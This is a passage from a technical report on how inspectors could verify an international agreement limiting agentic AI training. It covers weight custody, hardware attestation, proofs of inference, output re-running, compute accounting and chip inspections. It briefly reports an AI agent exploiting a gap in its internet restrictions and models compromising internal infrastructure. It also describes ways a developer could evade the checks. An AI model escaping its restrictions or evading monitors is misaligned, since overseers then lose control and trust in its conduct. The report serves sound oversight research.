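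Nobody can train a copy of A elsewhere if nobody can take A out of these buildings. Limits on outgoing data could help keep it inside. Scher and Thiergart propose connections that are fast enough to send out a model's text but too slow for chips to take part in training across several sites. The same limits would slow the removal of weights. At 1 megabyte per second, a connection could carry about 250 answers of 4 kilobytes every second, but copying 2 terabytes of weights would take 23 days. Inspectors would have time to notice a steady outflow, provided they monitored the total amount of data sent.

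In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of this kind of custody as medium and estimated that it would take one to five years. The hardest requirement is protection against insiders. A company's ordinary security guards against outside thieves, but under a treaty the party that wants to take a copy out may be the developer or the state that hosts the data centre. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that countries cooperate on security, and call for significant early investment.

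Events in 2026 suggest that this investment is still necessary. In July, OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's internal infrastructure, according to Стандарт. In September, according to Digital Trends, an OpenAI agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot, and the company halted training of its most powerful models in response. Neither article mentions any weights leaving the company. But a site that cannot reliably control its own agents' connections could hardly assure a foreign government that no copy of A has left.

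Scher and Thiergart also consider ways to control weights without confining them to a few buildings. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could decrypt them, though those chips may not be secure enough. More speculatively, one layer of the model could run only in a monitored centre, which would leave every copy elsewhere incomplete as long as nobody could reproduce the missing layer.

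Even with perfect custody, the developer could make B inside the secured building, which contains both A and the chips that could train it. Custody reduces the number of places inspectors have to watch, but they still need to know what the chips there are doing.

### Published weights

None of these remedies works well once a developer publishes A for anyone to download. People often make derived models by training weights that someone else published, as Chaudhry and DeepSeek both did with Qwen models.

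While A stays secret, "the developer of A did no agentic reinforcement learning on any copy" and "nobody did agentic reinforcement learning on any copy" amount to the same claim. Once the weights are published, a stranger can produce B, which makes the second claim false even if the first is true. The developer can reasonably answer only for the first, so it could comply fully while the agreement failed in its purpose. To prevent this, the duty to register derived models would have to bind everyone who downloads A, including people in countries that never signed the agreement.

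Shavit opposes enforcement on that scale. To enforce such rules on all hardware, governments would have to monitor citizens' personal computers, which he calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He proposes instead to regulate how developers create the most dangerous models.

An agreement could apply the same idea to publication and require approval before a developer releases weights that others could easily turn into an agent. The drawback is that published models benefit many people, and Shavit himself argues that developers should release many types of model openly. The rule would also come too late for weights that are already public, since nobody can recall every copy.

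For those weights, control over chips is the main option left. Scher and Thiergart describe restrictions that would allow most of the world's AI chips to run or train only models approved by an international authority, and they estimate this would take two to six years. They think it is probably infeasible to bring all consumer hardware under such an authority, so the restrictions would likely not cover a model that runs on a home computer. Restrictions on data centres alone could still be effective if the model runs far more slowly on consumer hardware.

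## How can a verifier tell whether the deployed model is the certified one?

A certificate for weights A protects the public only if A is the model that answers their questions. A developer that holds both A and a derived model B could obtain a certificate for A and offer customers B. To rule this out, the Verifier needs evidence for three statements:

- The file that the developer presents contains the certified weights.
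- The chips that serve customers have loaded those weights.
- The answers that customers receive came from them.

### From the certified file to the customer's answer

A hash is enough for the first statement, because A and B have different hashes if they differ in even one weight. But a match shows only that the developer has a copy of A, which could sit unused on one machine while B runs on the others.

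A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as compression that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The developer could declare its compression program, and the Verifier could run it on A and hash the result. This works only if the program produces exactly the same file every time. Some methods use sample texts to decide how to round the weights, so the declaration would have to include those texts.

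The second statement is harder to support because a service may run more than one set of weights. The Verifier needs a hash of every adapter as well as of A. Many services also use several models and send easy questions to a cheaper one. Each model then needs its own certificate, and each answer needs a record of which model wrote it. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer's code might send safety-related questions to a safer model, so inspectors also have to examine the code that routes questions.

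For the third statement, the Verifier needs the full input that the model received. This can include instructions from the developer, earlier messages and web search results, and the customer may have typed none of these. Under a tool-only agreement, there is also the problem that the surrounding software can turn A into an agent even though every output comes from A. All the methods below would still report a match, so inspectors would have to check that software separately.

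Honest companies also run models incorrectly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests of companies that host the open model Kimi K2. At some of these companies, the model's tool calls were only 61 to 72% similar to those of a reference version. The paper also describes a fault at Anthropic that made its models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and went unnoticed for weeks. A Verifier that treated every mismatch as a violation would accuse many compliant developers.

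### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about what it is running. Baker and colleagues propose a version that they call a workload certificate. It depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and on a private key inside the chip that its owner cannot read or replace. For a deployed model, the procedure could be:

1. The chip starts with the approved system software.
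2. The developer loads a model and declares which parts of the memory hold its weights.
3. The system software hashes those parts while the model answers a prompt.
4. The chip signs a certificate with the hash, the prompt, the answer and a random number from the Verifier. The random number prevents the developer from presenting an old certificate.
5. The Verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the certified one.

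This method would distinguish A from even a very lightly trained B, because it compares the models' weights rather than their behavior. It would also detect an adapter, provided the hash covers all the numbers that affect the output.

That condition is difficult to meet. The system software must check the developer's declaration in step 2, because a developer might store the real weights in disguised form. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Large models also run on many chips at once, and a chip without the approved software could do unrecorded work for the others. The chips would therefore have to check one another's certificates.

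The hardware may not be secure enough either. Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in similar technologies from Intel and AMD, and note that a graduate student broke one of Intel's certified security modules with a laptop in 2020. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million data-centre chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

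Attestation may still be good enough between a regulator and a domestic company. The UK AI Security Institute has used related features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic. A treaty between rivals is a harder case because the state under inspection may control the factory that makes the chips.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular output follows from a particular input and a committed set of weights, so the Verifier does not have to trust the developer's chips. A complete proof covers every step of the calculation, so it would distinguish A from B however similar their answers are.

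The drawback is that the proof takes a long time to produce. A language model performs one pass through its network for each token it writes. Karvonen and colleagues report that one recent system needs about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. They also cite zkLLM, a system from 2024, which needs 803 seconds per pass for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving each token of a 2,000-token answer separately would take more than 18 days.

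Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce this cost by checking only a small part of the calculation. Their protocol uses the activations, which are the intermediate values that the network's neurons compute on the way to an answer. The developer has already published a commitment to A's weights, and the protocol then works as follows:

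1. The Prover runs the model and sends the answer together with a commitment to all the activations.
2. The Verifier chooses a random path through the network, from an output neuron back to the input, with one neuron in each layer.
3. For each neuron on the path, the Prover reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the corresponding weights of A.
4. The Verifier recalculates each neuron on the path.

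The calculation for neuron j is

aⱼ = φ( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ ),

where the aᵢ are the incoming activations, the wᵢⱼ are A's weights and φ is a simple fixed function. The Prover has to commit to the activations before it learns the path, so it cannot adjust them to fit.

Anchuri and colleagues compared their protocol with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B. They measured the times on their own machine and took zkLLM's proof size from the original zkLLM paper.

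| | zkLLM | Lightweight protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the Prover | 388.3 s | 5.8 ms to commit, plus about 0.007 ms per revealed entry |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | about 3.4 MB |
| Time for the Verifier | 2.36 s | 12.44 ms |

The lightweight protocol reveals some of the weights and activations, which a complete zero-knowledge proof would hide. It also gives a weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. For an input q, it says that

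P[ Δ( A(q), B(q) ) > δ and the test accepts ] ≤ ε.

Here Δ measures how much the outputs of the two models differ, δ is a threshold and ε is a small probability of error. The Verifier will probably notice a substitute model whose output differs from A's by more than δ. The guarantee does not cover smaller differences, and a lightly trained B may well differ from A by less than δ on ordinary questions.

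The test might still detect such a model, depending on its tolerance for rounding errors. Suppose a neuron receives the activations 0.5 and 0.2, A's weights are 0.4 and −0.3, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The correct activation is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.140. If training has changed the first weight to 0.401 in B, the developer's record will contain 0.1405. The Verifier would notice this difference of 0.0005 with a tolerance of 0.0001 but not with one of 0.001.

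In the one experiment that compares a model with its fine-tuned version, Anchuri and colleagues ran the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 texts. The weights differed by about 5% on average, and the activations by 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last. The activation differences are encouraging, but they do not directly give the error that the Verifier would find in step 4. A short training run could also change the weights by far less than 5%.

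Anchuri and colleagues also considered a Prover that can invent activations instead of honestly running a substitute model. All the strategies they tested failed, but in general a single path has at most a 1/N chance of finding one false neuron in a layer of N neurons. If N is 4,096, the Verifier would need about 12,300 random paths to find it with 95% probability. At 3.4 MB per path, those paths would total about 42 GB for one answer. Anchuri and colleagues leave a full guarantee for language models as an open problem.

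### Re-running a sample of outputs

The Verifier can also run some of the customers' prompts through a trusted copy of A and check whether the answers match those the customers received. This copy could perhaps be kept on a computer that neither side can tamper with. The developer has to keep the prompts, the answers and the random seeds.

Re-running the model on a response takes less time than generating the response did. A model normally generates one token at a time, but the Verifier already has the finished text and can process all its tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

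As with training, even an honest re-run may give a different result. In one test cited in the Token-DiFR paper, a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, although it always chose the most likely token. Token-DiFR therefore measures how far each token is from the one A should have chosen.

A model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. Many services then add random noise and choose the token with the highest total,

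zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ,

where T is a setting called the temperature and gᵢ is noise generated from the seed. The Verifier uses the same seed, so it adds the same noise. It then subtracts the total of the developer's token from the total of the token that it would have chosen itself. Suppose the Verifier's copy of A gives "search" a total of 5.20 and "buy" a total of 5.19. If the developer's answer contains "buy", the difference is only 0.01, which rounding could explain. A difference of 3 would point to other weights or settings.

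More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The remaining differences are too small to judge one at a time, so the Verifier averages them over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues measure the test's accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. When the provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits without declaring it, the test reached an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the model's working memory typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

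These experiments covered three models with nine configurations each, none of them fine-tuned versions of the model. If light training changed B's token scores about as much as compression does, B would probably be as easy to detect as a compressed model. Smaller changes could be indistinguishable from noise. For one of the three models, it was already hard to distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the Verifier had to allow for different types of chips.

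#### Exact repetition

Much of this noise may be avoidable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traces it to the order in which chips add numbers. Chips round after each addition, so the order can change the result. If a chip kept only three digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 would give 1.00, because rounding would remove each 0.004, while 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) would give 1.01.

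The order of addition looks random from outside, but Cankaya found that it is usually fixed once the conditions are. Repeated runs gave results that were identical down to the last bit if five conditions stayed the same, which the developer would therefore have to record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed format that the service uses
- the way the model is split across chips, both for reading the prompt and for writing the answer
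- the versions of all relevant software, including any custom code
- the number of requests that the chips process together at each step.

Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. To reproduce the text, the Verifier also needs the seed and the sampling settings. Software that uses atomic functions is an exception, because these functions add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya found them only in code for some compressed models and reports that they have become rare. An agreement could forbid them in deployed systems.

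The Verifier may not need the same chips as the developer. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round numbers. It exactly reproduced the intermediate values of individual blocks of a model with 4 billion weights, except for very short texts on one chip type. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Most of the leading models are of this type.

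If a computation could be repeated exactly, A and B would be much easier to tell apart. The developer could store a hash of the last-layer activations at the end of a long text. Even if B wrote the same words as A, its slightly different weights would almost certainly change some of these activations, and the hash would not match. Cankaya varied chips, software and compression but did not test a lightly trained model, so this conclusion is inferred from how the arithmetic works.

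But a matching hash does not prove that A wrote the answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that records of activations show only that a model processed a text. The Verifier should therefore also use the seed to check that A would have chosen every token, and the developer must not be able to choose the seed after seeing the answer. If every token matches, the customer received exactly the answer that A would have given. Even if B was running in the background, it had no effect on that answer.

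#### Costs and confidential prompts

The Verifier needs only a sample, so checking takes little computation. Cankaya considers 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion weights for every token. Checking them takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which three modern server processors could complete in a day. Imitating the chips' rounding would take at least ten times as much computation, or about 30 processors. With 32,000 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, the number of processors rises to roughly 2,750.

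Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Prompts can contain medical records or state secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to store their prompts. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting customers with small amounts of data, who would only have to assure the Verifier that their use complied. Each exemption reduces the share of answers the Verifier can sample.

### Comparing answers from outside

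An inspector who gets no records from the developer can still question the service as a customer would. In model equality testing, a method that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2025, the Verifier sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of A. It then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The test compares how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets:

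D = E[ k(a, a′) ] + E[ k(s, s′) ] − 2 E[ k(a, s) ].

Here a and a′ are answers from A, s and s′ are answers from the service, and k measures the similarity of two answers, for example the share of positions where they have the same character. D is close to 0 if the service runs A. Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 60% of positions on average, while an answer from A and one from the service agree at 57%. Then D = 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.57 = 0.06. The Verifier would compare this value with the values of D that arise by chance when both sets of answers come from A.

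Karvonen and colleagues describe another test. For each prompt, the Verifier draws one answer from the service and typically 100 from A, then ranks the service's answer among A's by the probability A assigns to each. If the service runs A, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks suggests a different model.

These tests require no special hardware and little or no cooperation from the developer, but they need more data than a re-run with a known seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested a simple statistical comparison based on the average probability A gives to the tokens in an answer. It needed about five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, such as compressed weights, and they showed that a provider can deliberately defeat it with simple methods.

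A lightly trained B is especially hard to detect from outside. Suppose B's training changed its answers to only one in 500 ordinary questions. A test with 1,000 such questions would include about two that B answers differently, and averaging over all 1,000 would shrink D from 0.06 to about 0.0001. The Verifier could make detection more likely by choosing tasks that agentic reinforcement learning would affect, such as a purchase over several pages in a simulated web shop. But a developer might recognise unusual test questions and answer them with A. Anchuri and colleagues mention this practice of showing auditors a different model from the one users get. The test questions should therefore resemble tasks that real customers send.

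### How many answers the Verifier has to check

If a developer uses another model for only some answers, the Verifier may miss them all. Let p be the share of answers that come from the other model and k the number of answers that the Verifier picks at random. If each check is perfect, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose 0.1% of answers come from B and the Verifier checks 3,000. The chance that all 3,000 came from A is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the Verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one answer from B. If B's share were 0.01%, the Verifier would have to check about 30,000 answers for the same chance.

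The sample size a verifier needs hardly depends on the total number of answers, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. A service that gives a billion answers a day needs no larger sample than one that gives a million, although 0.1% of the answers is a million at the first service and a thousand at the second.

Real checks are less than perfect. If a check recognises an answer from B with probability d, the formula becomes

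P = 1 − (1 − p d)ᵏ.

With d = 0.2, which is plausible if B and A usually give the same answer, 3,000 checks would detect B only 45% of the time. The Verifier would need about 15,000 checks to get back to 95%. A method that is better at telling similar models apart would therefore reduce the number of answers the Verifier has to check.

### Models used inside the company

The 95% applies only to the answers from which the Verifier drew its sample. Suppose a company gives customers 10 million answers in a month, all from A, while its researchers use B on separate machines and receive 1 million answers. B produced 9% of all the company's answers. But its share of the customers' answers is zero, so

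P = 1 − (1 − 0)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.

A larger sample would not help. The Verifier could check all 10 million customer answers with a perfect method, find that each came from A, and still know nothing about B.

The internal research model in the July incident at Hugging Face would have been in this blind spot. Agentic reinforcement learning is itself a form of internal use, since the model must produce large numbers of rollouts that no customer sees.

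An agreement could extend the sample to internal use by requiring developers to log every answer that any of their models produces. The Verifier could then check researchers' answers in the same way as customers'. But a developer that wanted to hide B would not log B's answers. The methods described so far check only declared or visible uses. Attestation is an exception if every chip has to issue certificates and the developer cannot suppress them. Finding unlogged answers requires an account of what all the developer's chips were doing.

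### The origin constraint

The Verifier needs to know how a model was trained as well as which model wrote the logged answers. Suppose a developer truthfully records that B answered a set of prompts and supplies B's weights. The Verifier can run B on those prompts and get exactly the same text, but this does not show how the developer trained B.

For this case, Baker and colleagues propose an "origin constraint", which requires any model used for large-scale inference to have a declared training history. The hash of the weights in every inference record would have to match the final weights of a training transcript. B would fail this test until the developer supplied a transcript for it. That transcript would reveal the reinforcement learning unless it was falsified, and a falsified transcript would have to pass the checks on training described earlier.

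The constraint therefore links the training transcript to the inference records. Without it, a developer could present a valid transcript for model A and valid inference records for model B, and both would pass. The constraint would also make a hidden model less profitable, because the developer could not offer B to millions of customers without creating records it would have to explain.

A declared training history may still violate the rules, so the Verifier still has to examine the transcript and trace where the training data came from. The constraint also does not apply to inference that the Verifier cannot observe. If B runs on chips whose work nobody records, the Verifier has no hash to compare with the list of transcripts.

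Restricting the rule to large-scale inference leaves another gap. Baker and colleagues focus on activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A company could let 50 researchers use B on far fewer chips, and the rule would not require a training history even if the Verifier knew about this use. A tool-only agreement that forbids any agentic reinforcement learning would need a much lower threshold, so inspectors would have to examine many more small uses.

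## How could a verifier establish that no training was left undeclared?

A training run that never took place leaves nothing to inspect, but a Verifier can establish its absence by identifying everything that could have carried it out and showing that all of it was being used for something else. Similarly, if a delivery van's odometer rises by 400 km in a week and the delivery records explain 395 km, the driver cannot have taken that van on a secret trip of 50 km.

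For AI training, the developer's chips take the place of the van. Let K be the number of chip-hours they could have supplied in a given period, cᵢ the chip-hours that the Verifier has confirmed for declared workload i, and h the smallest number with which anyone could carry out the forbidden run. The Verifier can rule out the run if

K − Σ cᵢ < h.

The conclusion holds only if K includes every chip the developer could use, the confirmed figures are not too high, and no declared workload is itself forbidden. This method, called compute accounting, makes a transcript evidence against undeclared training, because the transcript shows what some of the chips were doing and so reduces the capacity that could have been used for anything else.

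The Verifier needs records made while the chips were running, because inspectors cannot measure chip-hours afterward the way they can reweigh a stock of uranium. Monitoring therefore has to start before the period it is meant to cover.

### Correct and complete declarations in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that none of it goes into weapons. A declaration is correct if the declared material is in the stated places and amounts, and complete if the state has no other nuclear material.

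Iraq had such an agreement, and the IAEA regularly inspected the material Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large undeclared programme to produce material for nuclear weapons, part of it at a site the agency already visited. Earlier inspections had concentrated on declared material, so they had little chance of finding the programme.

The agency and its member states then strengthened the system, and in 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol that states can adopt on top of their agreements. According to the IAEA, the protocol gives inspectors access to more information and more locations, including uranium mines and any buildings on nuclear sites in which the state has declared no nuclear material.

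In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, and 137 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of the 137, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion". For another 61, it could confirm this only for declared material. The agency therefore reached a conclusion about completeness for about 40% of the 190 states.

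Inspectors of AI training would find it harder to draw credible conclusions about a developer if they did not know how many chips it owned when monitoring began. The IAEA has the same problem with some states that have little or no nuclear material. An older type of protocol suspends these states' duty to give an initial report on all their nuclear material, and the IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion about them.

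An inspector that cannot confirm a declaration is complete can withhold assurance, as the IAEA has done with Iran. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) responds to a request from the agency's board to assess whether Iran might have undeclared nuclear material. In a statement that also mentions Iran's stockpile of more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, the IAEA says it cannot provide assurance that the country's nuclear programme is exclusively peaceful until Iran helps resolve the outstanding issues. Withholding assurance is a weaker finding than declaring a violation, and it puts the burden of providing more information on the state.

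A tool-only agreement could adopt the same levels of finding. An inspector might certify that a developer's declared training contained no agentic reinforcement learning, but would have to investigate undeclared work before concluding that the developer had done none at all.

### The four claims a verifier has to check

Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to large-scale AI. They divide verification into four subgoals. If all four claims are true, it follows that the developer did no forbidden large-scale work. The right-hand column applies each subgoal to a tool-only agreement.

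| Subgoal | What the Verifier checks | A violation it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses of chips are accurate | The developer presents reinforcement learning as supervised training |
| 1.B | Declared uses comply with the rules | An accurately declared run trains on scored agent rollouts |
| 2.A | Known data centres did no undeclared work | The developer trains a copy of a certified model on registered chips and leaves the run out of its records |
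| 2.B | There are no hidden clusters of chips | The developer trains the copy in a building that inspectors do not know about |

Proof-of-learning, the stricter tests of transcripts, and the methods for matching answers to a certified model all belong to subgoal 1.A. An inspector works on subgoal 1.B by reading the loss function and tracing where the data came from. None of these methods addresses subgoals 2.A or 2.B, which correspond to completeness in nuclear safeguards.

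A developer that wants to hide a violation will choose the subgoal where the Verifier is least likely to notice it. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate a regime's chance of detecting a violation as the lowest of its chances across the four subgoals. Suppose a regime would detect violations of 1.A, 1.B and 2.A with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 80%, but a hidden cluster with a probability of only 20%. A rational violator would build a hidden cluster, so the regime would have a 20% chance of catching it. Improving the transcript checks so that they detect 99.9% of 1.A violations instead of 95% would not change that figure.

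The rule is approximate because a developer could split a violation across several subgoals, doing some of the computation in a hidden building and some within the margins of error at a declared site. It might also accept a higher risk of detection where the safer route is too expensive.

Using several independent methods for the same subgoal helps. If two methods each have a 50% chance of finding a hidden cluster and fail for unrelated reasons, together they have a 75% chance. Baker and colleagues therefore group the possible methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals on its own. The layers are security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

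### Weight snapshots and random chip inspections

The random weight snapshots in Shavit's system rely on security features in the chips. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece, or shard, of the weights. For each snapshot, the firmware copies the shard to storage the developer controls. It then either stores a hash of the shard in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server the Verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load other weights just before each snapshot.

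For each chip in their sample, inspectors check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of physical tampering. They can do this at the data centre, or the developer can send the chips to a neutral site if it does not want inspectors in its building.

The developer must then supply the shard that matches each hash and a transcript of a training run that produces a full set of weights containing that shard. Because a shard has millions of values or more, Shavit considers it plausible that a developer could not find a second legitimate run that would produce the same one. If he is right, an inspector who finds one hash from a hidden run can demand the history of the whole model. Refusing to cooperate would itself suggest guilt, as in a financial audit.

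#### How many chips to inspect

The Verifier does not need to inspect every chip. It has to find at least one of those that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit calculates the number of inspections as

s ≥ [ log(1 − p) / log( 1 − (H / (a T C)) · (1 − e^(−f Tₘ)) ) ] · (Tₘ / T),

where:

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- p is the probability of detection that the Verifier wants
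- H is the size of the forbidden run in arithmetic operations
- a is the number of operations that one chip can perform in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the number of chips in the fleet
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days.

A run of H operations that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so H/(aTC) is the share of the fleet that takes part. The chance that a participating chip has stored at least one snapshot during the monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f Tₘ). Multiplying that chance by the share of participating chips gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip reveals the run. The fraction with the two logarithms converts this result into the total number of inspections needed, and the factor Tₘ/T spreads them over the length of the run.

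One row of Shavit's table concerns a projected model called Chinchilla-280B, with a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The calculation assumes Nvidia H100 chips working at full speed, one snapshot per chip every ten days and a 90% chance of detection:

| Size of the run | Computing time on H100 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year | Size of the fleet | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
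| 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations | 115,000 chip-days | 314 | 100,000 | 771 |

When T is 365 days and Tₘ is 30 days, the run uses 0.314% of the fleet. Each participating chip has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot, so a random inspection has about a 0.3% chance of finding one. The Verifier therefore needs log(0.1) / log(0.997), or about 771, inspections over the year, which is 63 a month.

Inspectors would have to check more chips to catch smaller runs. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ operations, they would have to check 24,300 chips a year in the same fleet.

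Shavit's calculations assume rules that allow training up to a limit. A snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit is not evidence of a violation, because the developer could still have stopped in time. He therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. A tool-only agreement has no such allowance, so a snapshot from any point in a forbidden run would be evidence of a violation.

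Several companies, perhaps under pressure from their government, could each contribute a few chips to one hidden run. To detect this, an international Verifier would have to treat all the world's chips as one fleet. Shavit estimates that catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with about 280 at the IAEA in 2021.

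#### What the design leaves open

Companies also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and a chip cannot easily detect whether it is training a neural network. Until someone solves this problem, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the developer allows the Verifier to monitor, which leaves a gap in subgoal 2.A that a covert adversary could exploit.

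Some components of the system exist. Nvidia has used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, and several companies sell chips that can attest to the software they run. However, logging firmware of the kind Shavit describes does not appear to be in use in 2026, and current chips are not secure enough to make a state-level adversary's logs reliable.

### Hardware receipts that add up to a data centre's capacity

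The snapshots are samples, so they can miss short runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would record all of a chip's work. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could read everything that goes in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside.

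The guarantee processors would produce a signed receipt for each result, recording which data the chip processed and how. The receipt would travel with the result to the next chip. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a set of weights, their processors could combine the three receipts into one for X + Y + Z operations. They could then replace that receipt with one showing only that the total was below a limit, without revealing the exact figure. The processors could trace a finished model back to its random starting weights by following the receipts.

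Receipts can also support a claim that a forbidden training run did not happen. The developer would show that none of its recorded workloads contributed to such a run, and that their operations add up to the data centre's total capacity. Suppose a data centre can perform 100 units of computation in a month. If the receipts show 60 for supervised training, 25 for answering customers and 5 for weather simulations, and the guarantee processors confirm idle time worth 9, only 1 unit is left for undeclared work.

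Petrie and colleagues write that an analysis of receipts could in principle determine whether a developer trained a model by reinforcement learning. They doubt that this alone would be very useful, because safety depends on more than the training method. It would still be enough for a tool-only agreement that bans reinforcement learning itself.

Petrie and colleagues mention the unsolved problem that data from outside the monitored chips could contain the results of computation that no receipt covers. Distillation is one example, so the Verifier would need receipts for model-written data as well as for the training that uses it.

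David Dalrymple originally proposed that this hardware would enforce agreed rules by itself, so no authority would need to know who owned the chips or where they were. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible for early versions, because many rules are too imprecise for a chip to check and complete trust in a new device would be unjustified. They expect that inspectors would have to examine some devices, which requires a register of owners and locations.

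The hardware is still at the design stage. Baker and colleagues report that it received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and that a wider group of hardware mechanisms was expected to receive $2 million to $10 million in 2025. They also mention a limited open-source version of signed workload certificates from 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the hardware in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. As of 2026, no data centre is known to use the hardware.

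### Network taps

A network tap is a device that copies data passing between chips or servers. During training, chips constantly exchange numbers such as gradients, so a tap can let the Verifier observe their work without having to trust the chips.

Baker and colleagues outline a procedure in which the taps record a random sample of all traffic, including kernels, the small programs that tell the chips what to calculate. The Verifier re-runs some of the kernels on computers that both sides trust to confirm that they do what the developer says. It then checks whether the recorded programs and data fit the declared workload and leave no room for another one. Taps could also test what the chips hold in memory. If a tap filled most of a cluster's memory with random data and the cluster could return it, little space would be left for an undeclared model.

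Taps on the links between chips would be the most informative but also the hardest to build. These links carry terabytes per second, and manufacturers often build them into the same package as the chip, so engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the world. Links between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes per second, and their designs are more open, but a tap there would miss everything that happens inside a server. Even at that speed, a full copy of the traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap could keep only a small sample.

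Encryption is another problem, because the Verifier cannot interpret traffic unless the developer shares the keys. There is also no complete method for deducing from recorded traffic that a cluster did only the declared work. Baker and colleagues listed both the tap and the traffic analysis as open problems in 2025.

### Power meters and other sensors

Sensors would measure physical quantities such as a chip's power use or temperature. Ordinary electricity meters, which anyone can buy today, can show when servers are active. Converting the readings into an amount of computation is much harder.

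One approach counts the active chip-hours and asks how many of them the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical speed that a chip achieves on useful work. It ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the task and the quality of the software. Developers often reach about 50% when training large models.

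A small error in this number has large effects. Take 1,000 chips that run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and can each perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Suppose the Verifier has confirmed declared work of 1.037 × 10²⁴ operations:

- At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the declared work explains 720,000 chip-hours, and the account balances.
- At 50%, it explains only 576,000 chip-hours, and 144,000 are missing.

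If the Verifier assumes 40% utilisation but the developer achieves 50%, the developer can use a fifth of its capacity for hidden work, and its declared work will still appear to account for all of it. If the Verifier assumes 50% and an honest developer achieves only 40%, the developer will appear to be hiding a fifth of its capacity. Baker and colleagues would assume a utilisation near the best achievable and, if necessary, help honest developers reach it. This help would save developers money on computing, but it would in effect transfer technology from one state to another.

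A second approach estimates operations directly from power use. The relationship between the two depends on temperature, clock speed, the type of calculation and the age of the chip. Meta found that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. A third approach compares each chip's pattern of power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. The Verifier could obtain the expected pattern by running the declared work on a similar machine of its own, but a developer might be able to design a different workload with the same pattern.

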